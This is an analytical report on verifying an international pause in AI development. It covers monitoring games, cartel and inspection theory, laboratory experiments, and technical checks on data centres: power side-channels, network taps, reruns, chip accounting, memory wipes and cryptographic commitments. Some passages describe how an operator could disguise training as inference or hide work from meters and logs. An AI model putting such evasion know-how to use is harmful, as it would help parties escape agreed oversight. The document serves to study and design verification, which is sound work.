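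The formula assumes that the parties can return to where they were before a suspension. A cartel can restore its old price, but AI developers could not undo seven periods of racing. They would resume the pause with more capable models and possibly with a different company in front, which might no longer accept the old terms. Developers would also be tempted to agree after each alarm that it was probably false and skip the suspension. If they expected this, the alarm would no longer deter anyone.

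### When each side has its own signal

Everyone in Green and Porter's market sees the same price, an arrangement called public monitoring. Rival states often have private monitoring instead, where A's intelligence service forms a view of what B is doing and B doesn't know what that view is.

Aoyagi and colleagues explain why this makes cooperation harder. If A is confident that B is complying when A's own alarm goes off, A concludes that the alarm is probably false. If A resumes racing, B, having done nothing wrong, will probably notice and retaliate. If A ignores the alarm, B never learns of it and the deal continues. So A prefers to ignore it. But if B expects A to ignore alarms, B can safely cheat. With a public signal, both sides know that the alarm has sounded and that a response is due.

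Cooperation is still possible, but in theory it requires randomised strategies. In one type of equilibrium, each player is initially unsure whether the other is a cooperator or a permanent cheater, so it can learn something from a bad signal. In another, constructed by Ely and Välimäki (2002), each player randomises so that the other does equally well by cooperating or defecting, whatever has happened so far. If the temptation to cheat is about a third of the value of cooperation, a player would have to cooperate about 37 percentage points more often after a good signal than after a bad one. It is hard to imagine a government following such a rule, or its rival being able to tell that it was.

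Communication can restore some of what public monitoring provides. Compte (1998) and, separately, Kandori and Matsushima (1998) proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of cooperative outcomes if they announce their private signals to one another, because the announcements give them a common record to act on. To keep the announcements truthful, these constructions make each player's report affect what happens to the other players but not to the player who made it. Sugaya's later folk theorem shows that, under fairly general conditions, very patient players can in principle sustain cooperation without communicating, though the strategies are complicated.

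Real cartels seem to have preferred communication to private observation. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), a review of cartel studies cited by Aoyagi and colleagues, found that industry associations and joint sales agencies helped cartels by collecting and passing on information. Harrington and Skrzypacz found that cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins went to great lengths to share sales figures among their members. The evidence is indirect, but companies that risked prosecution would hardly have kept such records if private observation had been enough.

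An outsider can also produce the common signal. *Endogenous Monitoring in a Partnership Game* models firms that cannot collude because they observe one another too poorly. A self-interested monitor gathers private signals about the firms and sends a public message for a fee. If monitoring is cheap enough, collusion becomes possible. Under the monitor's preferred arrangement, more patient firms end up with less. This suggests that an intermediary could make an agreement between rival developers possible but might also capture much of its value.

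### Random inspections

So far *p* has been a property of the alarm, but an inspector can also choose it. Inspection games model an inspector with limited resources who checks whether another party follows rules it would gain by breaking. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) lists arms control, tax audits and fare evasion among their applications.

Suppose that *c* = 1, *d* = 0.9 and *g* = 3, as before, and that an inspection always detects a breach in the same period, cannot detect one that has already ended, and never gives a false alarm. A complying party then has 9 to lose, so inspecting a random third of the periods is enough to deter cheating. Inspecting every third period on a schedule that B knows provides almost no deterrence, because B can cheat between inspections. If each inspection detects only 80% of breaches, random inspections have to cover about 42% of the periods.

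An inspector also has to be willing to keep inspecting. Suppose an inspection lowers A's payoff by 1, and a breach that A fails to inspect lowers it by 10. If A expected B to comply, A would not inspect, and B would then cheat. In the equilibrium of this simple one-period game, A inspects a third of the time and B cheats a tenth of the time. B's rate of cheating makes A indifferent, because inspecting lowers A's payoff by 1 and not inspecting lowers it by 10 × 0.1 = 1 on average.

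A can do better by publicly committing to an inspection rate in advance, without announcing the dates. If A commits to inspecting slightly more than a third of the time, B does best by always complying, and A's average loss falls from 1 to about one third. Avenhaus and colleagues call this leadership, and it is a central result of inspection games. When the number of inspections is limited, *Recursive Inspection Games* finds that an inspector who commits to a random schedule can keep the other party acting legally as long as inspections remain. B is no longer deterred once it can see that A has used the last one.

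A is tempted to skip inspections for the same reason it is tempted to ignore a private alarm. It thinks B is probably complying, so looking or responding seems pointless. B can exploit that, so in addition to B promising to restrain itself, A has to commit to checking and to responding when a check finds something.

### Laboratory experiments

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people at Harvard play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player could pay 2 points to give their partner a larger benefit, and the pair then played another round with probability 7/8. In most sessions, the computer reversed one move in eight. Players saw what their partner had done but not what the partner had intended, so they couldn't tell whether a defection was deliberate or accidental.

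The table shows how often players chose to cooperate in their last four games:

| Benefit to partner divided by cost | Error rate | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% |
| 4 | none | 78% |

When the ratio was 1.5, constant defection was the only equilibrium. The two-sided detection condition also fails at that ratio, but it holds at the three higher ones. Moving from 1.5 to a ratio that met the condition mattered more than raising the ratio further. Even at the higher ratios, people defected in about half the rounds or somewhat fewer when errors were frequent. An error rate of one in sixteen did no measurable harm.

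At the three higher ratios, successful players were lenient, waiting for a second or third defection before retaliating, much as the two-of-three rule requires a second alarm. After a partner's first defection, players kept cooperating about two thirds of the time when errors were frequent and 42% of the time when there were none. At the highest ratio, a player who retaliated only after two defections in a row could expect nearly 30 points per game, compared with 21 for one who always defected.

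An estimated 23% of players at that ratio always defected anyway. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that these players hardly tried cooperating, so they never found out how well it would have worked. A developer convinced that its rivals would cheat could stay mistaken for the same reason.

Players can also exploit leniency. A player who defected once at the start and then played leniently would have earned more than any cooperative player, by 0.2% at the highest ratio and about 5% when the ratio was 2. Players did not use such strategies, but they had about 90 minutes and earned around $22 each. A company or government with months to plan and far more at stake would be more likely to find them. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, records one replication of the experiment, which succeeded.

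Those players all saw the same moves. The experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues compared public with private monitoring directly, with 206 people at New York University and a 90% chance that each game would continue for another round. One group saw the partner's actual choice. The other two received a signal about it that was wrong 10% of the time. Under public monitoring, both players saw both signals, and under private monitoring, each saw only the signal about the other. The rates below come from the last four games:

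| Monitoring | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 65% | 46% |
| Public, with errors | 73% | 58% |
| Private, with errors | 61% | 46% |

Theory suggests that private monitoring should be by far the hardest case, but players cooperated as often as they did with perfect information. They found it somewhat harder to coordinate, making the same choice 66% of the time, compared with 71% under public monitoring. Some players kept a running count of good and bad signals, and others stopped cooperating only after three bad signals in a row. The published version, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), concludes that such changes in strategy reduced the efficiency lost to noise.

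This is encouraging, but the players had help that states would not have. After every game they saw the complete history of both players' choices and signals, so they could learn how often a bad signal had been a mistake. They then started a new game with a different player. Rival developers would have one long game, and they might never learn whether an alarm was false.

The games also had only two players. In Duffy and Ochs (2009), whose results Aoyagi and colleagues reproduce, people in groups of 6 or 14 switched partners every round and saw only their own partner's moves. Cooperation broke down, although it was possible in theory. Five developers that each watched only one or two of the others might have similar trouble.

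The temptation to cheat was also small. In the New York experiment, one defection gained a player about a third of the value of a round of mutual cooperation. In the Harvard experiment, the gain was a third of the value of mutual cooperation at the highest ratio and twice that value at the lowest, where cooperation fell to 32%. Neither experiment tested a gain of three times the value of cooperation, as in the worked example above, let alone a prize that would end the game.

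## What can be verified inside a rival's data centres

The detection and false alarm rates in the previous section have to come from real checks on chips, buildings and people. Which checks a pause needs depends on what the parties have promised. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by a hardware engineering firm that is building such checks, gives three examples of claims a developer might want to prove:

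- This hardware only runs finished models (inference) and does not train them.
- The model in use is the one that passed agreed tests.
- Training follows agreed code and data.

All three claims concern hardware that the other parties know about. A pause also needs a fourth claim, that nobody has a large undeclared computing site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, makes the same division between declared and undeclared computing. The operator of a data centre declares what its chips are doing, and a verifier acting for the other parties looks for evidence that the declaration is false or incomplete.

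### Running models without training them

Training repeats one cycle many thousands of times. The chips process a batch of data, work out how to adjust the model, and update it. This gives their power draw a regular rhythm that inference lacks. A verifier can use the difference in three steps:

1. A sensor records the power or current that the chips draw.
2. Software compares the recording with examples of training, inference and other work.
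3. If a site that declared only inference shows the pattern of training, the verifier treats it as a possible breach and investigates.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tried this on one Nvidia H200, a high-end AI chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their software classified work as training, inference or other with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. For three of the four disguises, software trained on the other disguises caught at least 99% of the training.

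That is a strong result for a single chip, but a data centre would produce far more recordings. One chip yields 17,280 five-second recordings a day. If 3% of them caused false alarms, that chip would cause more than 500 a day. A verifier would have to look for patterns over hours or days instead of relying on individual recordings.

The chips' own readings are another source of evidence. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses a test set of 93 training workloads (59 of them disguised), 40 inference workloads and 19 that involve no machine learning. Collecting more detailed readings can greatly slow the work being monitored. The paper cites a method called WAVE that identifies inference with 87–93% accuracy but has an overhead of 1,200–5,300%, so an hour's work would take at least 13 hours.

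A single meter for the whole site would be simpler to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the reading as a fixed overhead plus the power used by AI, and examines whether a site has replaced its inference with training. In its example, power use during training rises and falls about 0.9 times per second. But the operator controls equipment between the chips and the meter, so the verifier cannot assume that this signal reaches the meter unaltered.

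Power readings are weaker evidence when a site does a little hidden work alongside its declared work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates how much hidden work a meter could miss. Even if the verifier also knows the number format of the declared work, the most that could be missed is between 0.41 and 1.16 machines' worth. With more measurements and strong assumptions about the hidden work, the upper limit falls to 0.059. The paper leaves it to later research to extend these figures to larger sites. If they carried over to a site with 1,000 machines, the first check could miss the work of at least 410 machines, and the second could miss no more than 59.

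*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies a different comparison, the signature check. The verifier gets temporary access to the operator's hardware, records the electrical signature of each permitted workload, and later flags anything that doesn't match. The check doesn't need examples of every kind of forbidden training, but each new permitted model or software update would probably need a new recording to avoid false alarms.

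Power readings can also be used in compute accounting, one of the methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a catalogue by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The operator lists its jobs and the chip-hours each one used. The verifier confirms the list and determines whether the unexplained hours would be enough for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the verifier can confirm how 95% of them were used. The remaining 360,000 are equivalent to 500 chips working all month. A forbidden run that needs 2 million chip-hours cannot fit within one month's unconfirmed hours, but over six months those hours add up to 2.16 million, which is enough. The verifier therefore has to keep a running total as well as check each month.

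MIRI also considers bandwidth limits especially promising. In its example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to anything outside the group. The group can still answer users' questions, because text takes up little data. Training across many groups would be slow, because they would have to exchange updates to the whole model. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one uncompressed update is 200 gigabytes and would take more than two days to send at one megabyte per second. Inspectors would check the cables and the limiter, and an unauthorised connection would be a breach. The limit does not prevent small training runs inside one group, and better methods of distributed training could weaken it.

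### Running the approved model

To show that a model in use is the one that passed the tests, the parties first need a record of the tested model. They can use a hash, which is a short string computed from a file. If any part of the file changes, the hash changes too. The verifier must then confirm that the operator is running the model with that hash.

One way to check which model a chip has loaded is attestation by trusted hardware. A protected part of the chip computes the model's hash and signs it with a secret key, and the verifier compares it with the approved hash. A wrong hash or a missing signature counts as a failure. The check is only as reliable as the chip and the companies that made it. According to MIRI's catalogue, basic versions should be available soon, but existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

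Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, recommends that researchers give much less priority to building complex chips that both rivals can trust. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics of this kind, he writes, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. His alternative is to rerun a random sample of the operator's work:

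1. A network tap, a device on the connection between the AI servers and the outside, computes hashes of all the traffic and sends them to both parties.
2. The operator keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it, and a list of what it contains.
3. The verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator has to enter the matching traffic into an isolated computing environment on its own site.
4. Inside, each party has a computer that it trusts. Both computers check the traffic against the hashes and the list, then rerun the request with the declared model and settings.
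5. The computers compare their conclusions and release only the agreed result.

The operator fails the check outright if the traffic is missing or does not match its hash. If the rerun produces a different output, the parties investigate, because the operator may have used another model, declared the wrong settings or had a technical fault. They also investigate if the two computers disagree. The traffic never leaves the operator's site, which protects customers' data and the model.

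*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes such a tap for inference services with outside customers. The tap has to cover every link between the data centre and the outside world. It makes the results of hidden work harder to send out, but doesn't directly prevent the work. More taps on the connections between chips could record data from the computation itself.

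Even if the operator is honest, rerunning the model may not reproduce the recorded answers exactly, because different chips or software can round numbers slightly differently. *DiFR* (2025) therefore treats the comparison as a statistical test. The operator declares the model, the number format, the settings for choosing words, and the seed for random choices. The verifier runs the declared model over the recorded questions and answers and scores how far the answers depart from what that model would be expected to produce. A low score is consistent with rounding differences, while a high score suggests a different model or different settings.

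Random sampling can catch a persistent breach with few reruns. If a fraction *f* of requests used an unapproved model and the verifier reran *n* requests at random, the chance of catching at least one violation would be 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 300 reruns, this is 95% if one request in a hundred broke the rule, but 26% if one in a thousand did. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day, so it could find much rarer breaches. But with one false mismatch per million checks, the operator would have to explain at least one a day on average. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how to determine whether a mismatch came from a technical fault or a deliberate breach.

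Reruns check the traffic that the tap recorded, but a server may also hold another model or a partly trained one in memory. To rule this out, the verifier can ask for proof that the operator has wiped the memory. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) describes a simple method in which the verifier fills the memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen blocks of it. If the device has kept 10% of its memory for something else, 50 requests have a 99.5% chance of including a block it could not store. The verifier also times the replies so that the device cannot get the blocks from a machine elsewhere.

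*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) found such methods feasible on small internet-connected devices, though slow ones took several seconds. An AI rack has far more memory. By one reader's interpretation of Amodo's first test on a rack, the wipe took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped.

### Training on agreed code and data

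Reruns can also check training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method for customers of commercial AI services that rival developers could adapt. The operator divides the training run into blocks and records the state of the model at the start and end of each, along with hashes of the records. The verifier chooses some blocks, reruns them with the declared code and data, and compares the resulting model with the recorded one. The difference is

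*e* = ‖*w*′ − *w*‖ / ‖*w*‖,

where *w* stands for the recorded numbers, *w*′ for the recomputed ones, and ‖ ‖ for the overall size of a list of numbers. If *e* is greater than an agreed threshold, the block fails. The threshold depends on how precisely the chips store numbers. Matching hashes show only that nobody has altered the records since the operator made them, so the verifier needs the rerun to show that the records are true.

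The verifier can check blocks independently and in parallel, and rerunning 1% of them takes about 1% of the original training compute. If one block in a hundred departs from the agreed method, a sample of 100 blocks has a 63% chance of including at least one of those blocks. If only a single block in the whole run departs from it, a 1% sample misses that block 99% of the time. A rule about the overall training method is therefore much easier to check than a ban on even small amounts of certain data.

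A successful check shows only that the declared training took place. The operator might also have trained something else, so the verifier still has to account for the remaining chip-hours. Baker and colleagues list another unsolved problem, recognising code and data designed to mislead a partial rerun. A reply in the online discussion of Cankaya's paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, suggests checking inference and auditing finished models until checks on training are ready.

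### Finding undeclared sites

The search for hidden computing can begin with the chips. Few companies make advanced AI chips, and a developer may be able to spread a training run over many smaller sites, so MIRI's catalogue expects tracking chips to be more reliable than looking for secret buildings. Chip accounting has three main steps:

1. Each party declares how many AI chips it has and where they are.
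2. The verifier compares the declarations with several years of sales records from chip and server makers, and with customs data.
3. Inspectors count the chips at each site and install cameras to make sure they stay there.

Finding fewer chips than the sales records show may indicate a breach, but some chips may have failed or the records may be wrong. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that sales records provide some assurance even against secret government projects, because these probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

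Verifiers might eventually be able to check chips' locations remotely. A server at a known location would send a chip a message, the chip would sign a reply, and the verifier would time the exchange. If the reply came back within 2 milliseconds, the chip could be at most 300 kilometres from the server, since no signal travels faster than light. MIRI's catalogue rates this method as less ready than physical inspection, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

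The chip count has to be very accurate. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the number of frontier AI chips worldwide at 20.2 million, so an error of 1% would leave 202,000 unaccounted for, enough for 20 hidden sites with about 10,000 chips each.

The verifier therefore has to look for buildings too. Satellite images can show the cooling equipment that distinguishes large data centres from most other buildings. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also suggests using infrared images, which can reveal heat from the chips, and records of electricity use. Inspectors can use a suspicious image to decide where to go, though it does not prove a breach. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to plan nuclear inspections. Declared sites need searching as well, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes inspecting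 them for undeclared chips and putting video cameras in areas that are not supposed to contain chips.

According to *How to Catch a GPU*, sites with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips are still mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, but smaller ones are much harder to distinguish. It also reports that the research organisation Epoch AI has located facilities housing 15% of the world's frontier chips. Epoch's catalogue focuses on large facilities that it could confirm from public sources, so an intelligence agency could probably find more. But estimates of the number of data centres above 10 megawatts range from 335 to 1,325, and cover only buildings labelled as data centres.

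IFP, a US think tank, says in an August 2026 report that checks on declared sites only work if the parties are confident that nobody has large undeclared sites. It recommends that US intelligence agencies track foreign computing much as they track nuclear material, using satellites, intercepted communications, human sources and data on chip sales. If governments needed an agreement before the technical checks were ready, these agencies would probably have to do much of the verification.

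### Evidence from people

A large secret project needs engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to implement, but think their effect is uncertain because it depends heavily on how many people know about the breach and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one person reports it is then 87% if 200 people know and 18% if 20 do. In practice, their decisions would not be independent, because a government that could punish the whole group might deter everyone at once.

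Inspectors can also interview staff and look for inconsistencies between their accounts. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes whistleblower protections among its verification mechanisms, so that employees can credibly confirm or dispute their employers' claims. It stresses that developers' own reports do not replace outside oversight.

A report from a whistleblower or an intelligence agency will often be too uncertain to establish a breach. It may be most useful for deciding which sites to inspect or which records to request. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat an operator's refusal to grant access as itself a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

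### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues organise these methods into six layers. A complete version of each layer could verify compliance on its own, and several together would provide redundancy:

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of what each chip does | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
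| Analog sensors | Power use, combined with reruns of declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and probably separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Human sources, cyber operations and intercepted communications | Hard for third parties to check |

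The scheme covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews. According to the paper describing it, states could eventually be confident in verifying rules for such projects, but operators could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation.

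The layers are described as largely independent, but the three technical ones would still share some risks because they all depend on the physical security of the same buildings.

MIRI's catalogue starts from three goals and asks what could achieve each:

| Goal | Ready soonest | Harder or later |
|---|---|---|
| Locate AI chips | Inspectors, who could start immediately if they had access | Chips that report their own locations |
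| Rule out large training runs | Bandwidth limits, with minor changes to existing technology | Reruns in a data centre that both sides trust |
| Confirm that test results belong to the right model | Basic attestation by existing chips | Attestation that can withstand a hostile state |

A secure processor that monitors an existing chip could also help rule out large training runs. The catalogue estimates that one version could be designed and tested in under two years.

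It concludes that the vast majority of its methods need years of research, but that states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed them very soon. Inspectors with enough access can replace much of the missing technology, though states would have to accept far more intrusive inspections now than they might need later. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, also finds that many agreements appear verifiable without speculative advances, but that some would require major investment.

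In August 2026, IFP still considered none of the technologies mature. It reported that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world were working on them.

### The pilots at Amodo and Lucid

Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with *DiFR* on a rack of H200 chips. Amodo's post also mentions work on power analysis and memory wipes, but gives no error rates or costs for the complete system.

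Lucid Computing, a startup, and a government-funded research institute are testing a broader combination of methods over 18 months. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a testbed of two servers with eight H100 chips each. The system is meant to show where the chips are, which model they have loaded, and whether their activity matches a signed list of jobs. The institute will independently try to defeat the system without showing Lucid its test plan in advance, and the partners have committed to publishing negative results.

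Lucid has so far announced targets but no results. One target is to estimate computing activity from power use with an error of at most 10%. In the earlier example of a site with 10,000 chips, a 10% error in one direction would amount to 720,000 chip-hours a month, twice the gap that worried the verifier. The estimate would therefore need support from other checks.

Lucid acknowledges that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster, that nobody has solved scaling to 100,000, and that the system cannot check undeclared hardware. It also cites Amodo's grades for the field as a whole, which show significant progress on the algorithms but delays in securing the computers that do the reruns, installing taps, and physical security and audits. Independent attempts to defeat a recomputation system had not started.

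Much of the cost is also unknown. Cankaya thinks verification equipment should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. IFP puts the price of a rack-scale AI system at more than $3 million, so these limits are about $300,000 and $30,000 per rack. A cluster for developing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars.

### Which commitments are easiest to check

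The evidence supports a rough ranking, from the easiest commitment to the hardest:

| Commitment | Main evidence | State of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Limit chips at large declared sites | Inspections and sales records | Possible now, given access |
| Have no large undeclared site | Chip records, satellites, intelligence | Mostly possible now for the largest sites |
| Use certain hardware only for inference | Power readings, bandwidth limits, compute accounting | Laboratory tests, some on single chips |
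| Run only approved models | Taps and sampled reruns | First pilots |
| Train only with agreed code and data | Reruns of recorded blocks | Research |
| Stop or limit algorithmic research | Staff and intelligence | No reliable technical check |
| Do safety work of a certain quality | Expert judgement | No agreed measure |

The order of the middle rows is uncertain, because a system that reran nearly all of a site's work would check several of these commitments at once. The top and bottom are clearer, because inspectors can count chips, whereas a researcher may be able to test a new training method on hardware too small for the rules to cover.

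Developers could limit algorithmic research indirectly by capping the computing power available for experiments or by agreeing which AI models may help with internal research. Amodo gives such internal use as an example of where a verifier might check the model. These limits would restrict automated research more than human research.

A verifier of safety work might confirm that a developer ran an agreed test on the right model and reported the true score. The verifier would still need to know whether the test measures the danger. MIRI's catalogue describes the science of such tests as in its early stages, and Baker and colleagues note that a limit can be fully verifiable without addressing the risk it was meant to reduce.

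A limit on computing power may become less effective over time. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, then after three years a developer could use the same number of chips to train a model that would originally have needed eight times as many. The limit would no longer restrain the developer as its rivals had intended, even if they could verify every chip.

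## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Many of the checks in the previous section need access to a rival's buildings, records or staff. A developer or government that is keeping its promise may still refuse access, because an inspector who sees enough to detect a breach may also see things worth stealing or attacking.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models two states, A and B. B may secretly build a new weapon. A can attack, build up its own forces, or offer B concessions in return for restraint. If B stays closed to inspection, A has only its own spies and satellites to detect a build-up. If B opens up, A is more likely to detect one, but it may also learn things that would help it in a war or an arms race.

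An agreement must therefore give A a high enough chance of detecting cheating to deter B, without giving A information so useful that A would rather exploit it than keep the deal. The first requirement sets a minimum level of inspection and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no level suits both sides.

The detection condition from earlier gives a simple illustration. Each period of cooperation is worth 1 to each side, the discount factor is 0.9, and there are no false alarms. Suppose full access would let A make a one-off gain of *h* by exploiting what it learned, and inspections that detect a breach with probability *p* would give it *hp*. Exploiting the information ends the deal, which costs A 9, so A keeps the deal only if *hp* is at most 9:

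| Value to A of full access (*h*) | Highest safe *p* | Deal possible if B gains 3 by cheating (needs 33%)? | Deal possible if B gains 6 (needs 67%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 75% | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | 45% | Yes | No |
| 40 | 22.5% | No | No |

In Coe and Vaynman's own model, A can also offer concessions to make the deal more attractive. The security requirement is then that A's payoff from exploiting its information plus B's payoff from expelling the inspectors and arming does not exceed the total value available to the two sides. If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Fear of cheating alone therefore doesn't explain why arms control is rare.

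Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and sites belonging to its Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. US officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

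Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but not armies or air forces. Britain opposed the inspections that wider limits would have required, partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it did not want other countries to know.

In the INF Treaty talks, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided that it could not accept them itself. The two sides agreed on a narrower plan that included a sensor at a missile factory. The sensor showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

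These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, which Coe and Vaynman take as evidence that the trade-off is common. But that figure measures the size of the races, not how much arming better inspections could have prevented. The INF case is more persuasive because the same two states failed with one inspection plan and succeeded with another. Even there, the inspection plan was not the only change, since Soviet leaders had also decided that their military's secrecy protected incompetence more than security.

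### What an AI inspection could expose

The trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets is worse when the restricted activity is small or resembles civilian work, and when the site holds other secrets. Both conditions are common with AI.

A rival that copied a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, would have the model without paying to train it. But an inspector rarely needs to read the weights, since a hash is enough to identify the model. The weights also take up hundreds of gigabytes, so they are hard to smuggle out unnoticed.

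Training methods are harder to protect. To confirm that a run followed agreed code, someone or something has to examine the code. An engineer who reads it once might remember a useful technique, and the inspected company could not undo the disclosure.

Military use probably creates the most severe trade-off. Inspecting a data centre that supports cyber operations could reveal targets, capabilities and the building's weak points, but exempting it would leave a place to hide forbidden training. The parties to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran accepted a similar gap. The deal provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman argue that such imperfect monitoring may still be enough. An AI agreement could similarly exempt military sites but limit the number of chips delivered to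 them, so that the parties would at least know how large the gap was.

A third party could inspect both sides and report only whether they were complying. This works only if both sides trust it to report honestly and to keep out the other side's spies. Alternatively, the check itself could give the inspector an answer without revealing the underlying data, as the INF sensor did.

### Committing to a training log

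Cryptography offers a simple way to commit to a record without revealing it. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) defines a commitment scheme with two phases. The sender first hands over a string that commits the sender to a value but reveals nothing about it. Later the sender reveals the value, and the receiver can confirm that it hasn't changed.

Suppose a developer keeps a training log with four entries, one per week. Each entry lists the jobs that the chips ran, the chip-hours used, and a hash of the model at the end of the week. The developer can commit to the log as follows:

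1. It adds a long random number to each entry and computes the hashes *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄. Without the random numbers, a rival could guess likely entries and see whether their hashes matched.
2. It hashes *h*₁ and *h*₂ together to get *h*₁₂, and *h*₃ and *h*₄ together to get *h*₃₄.
3. It hashes *h*₁₂ and *h*₃₄ together and publishes the result as the log's fingerprint.
4. Months later, an inspector picks an entry at random, say the third.
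5. The developer hands over entry 3 and its random number, along with *h*₄ and *h*₁₂.
6. The inspector computes *h*₃, combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, and combines that with *h*₁₂. If the result matches the published fingerprint, entry 3 is the original.

The other three entries stay secret. This structure, a Merkle tree, also works for long logs. With a million entries, the developer has to supply only 20 hashes for each entry it opens.

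A match proves that the developer wrote this entry before publishing the fingerprint, so it could not have rewritten the entry after learning which weeks the inspector would ask about. The entry could still be false, so the inspector needs independent evidence, as with the training records described earlier.

A match also doesn't show that the log is complete. If the developer trained a secret model and never logged it, the inspector could open every entry and find nothing wrong. The parties can partly fix this by requiring an entry for every known chip in every hour, which for 1,000 chips means 720,000 entries in a 30-day month. The inspector then names a chip and an hour, and the developer fails the check if it has no entry to open. The developer could still record forbidden work as idle time, so the inspector also needs power readings. Chips that the inspector doesn't know about would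 never appear in the log.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses the same method to check a single run of a model. The operator commits to all the intermediate values and reveals only those on a selected path. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. But the revealed values include some of the model's weights, so repeated checks would gradually expose more of the model.

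### The warhead protocol

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015).

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) explains a zero-knowledge proof with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob checks nine pairs of his choice. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in each.

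If each bag holds 37 marbles and each of the last two buckets already held 5,812, Bob counts 5,849 in both. He knows that the bags match but cannot work out that each holds 37, because he never saw what was in those buckets beforehand. If Alice had filled one pair of buckets unequally, Bob would have had only a one in ten chance of leaving that pair until last.

An inspector can use the same idea to compare a warhead due for dismantling with a reference warhead. Neutrons pass through each warhead and reach an array of detectors. The raw counts would form an image of the design, so the host secretly loads the detectors in advance with the negative of that image. A genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total, apart from statistical noise. Missing or substituted material makes some of the totals differ.

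The host could try loading one array with a negative that matches a fake. But the inspector randomly assigns the arrays to the warheads, so the false array has an even chance of being used on the reference warhead, which it won't match. According to Glaser (2015), the inspector has 50% confidence after one round and 95% after five.

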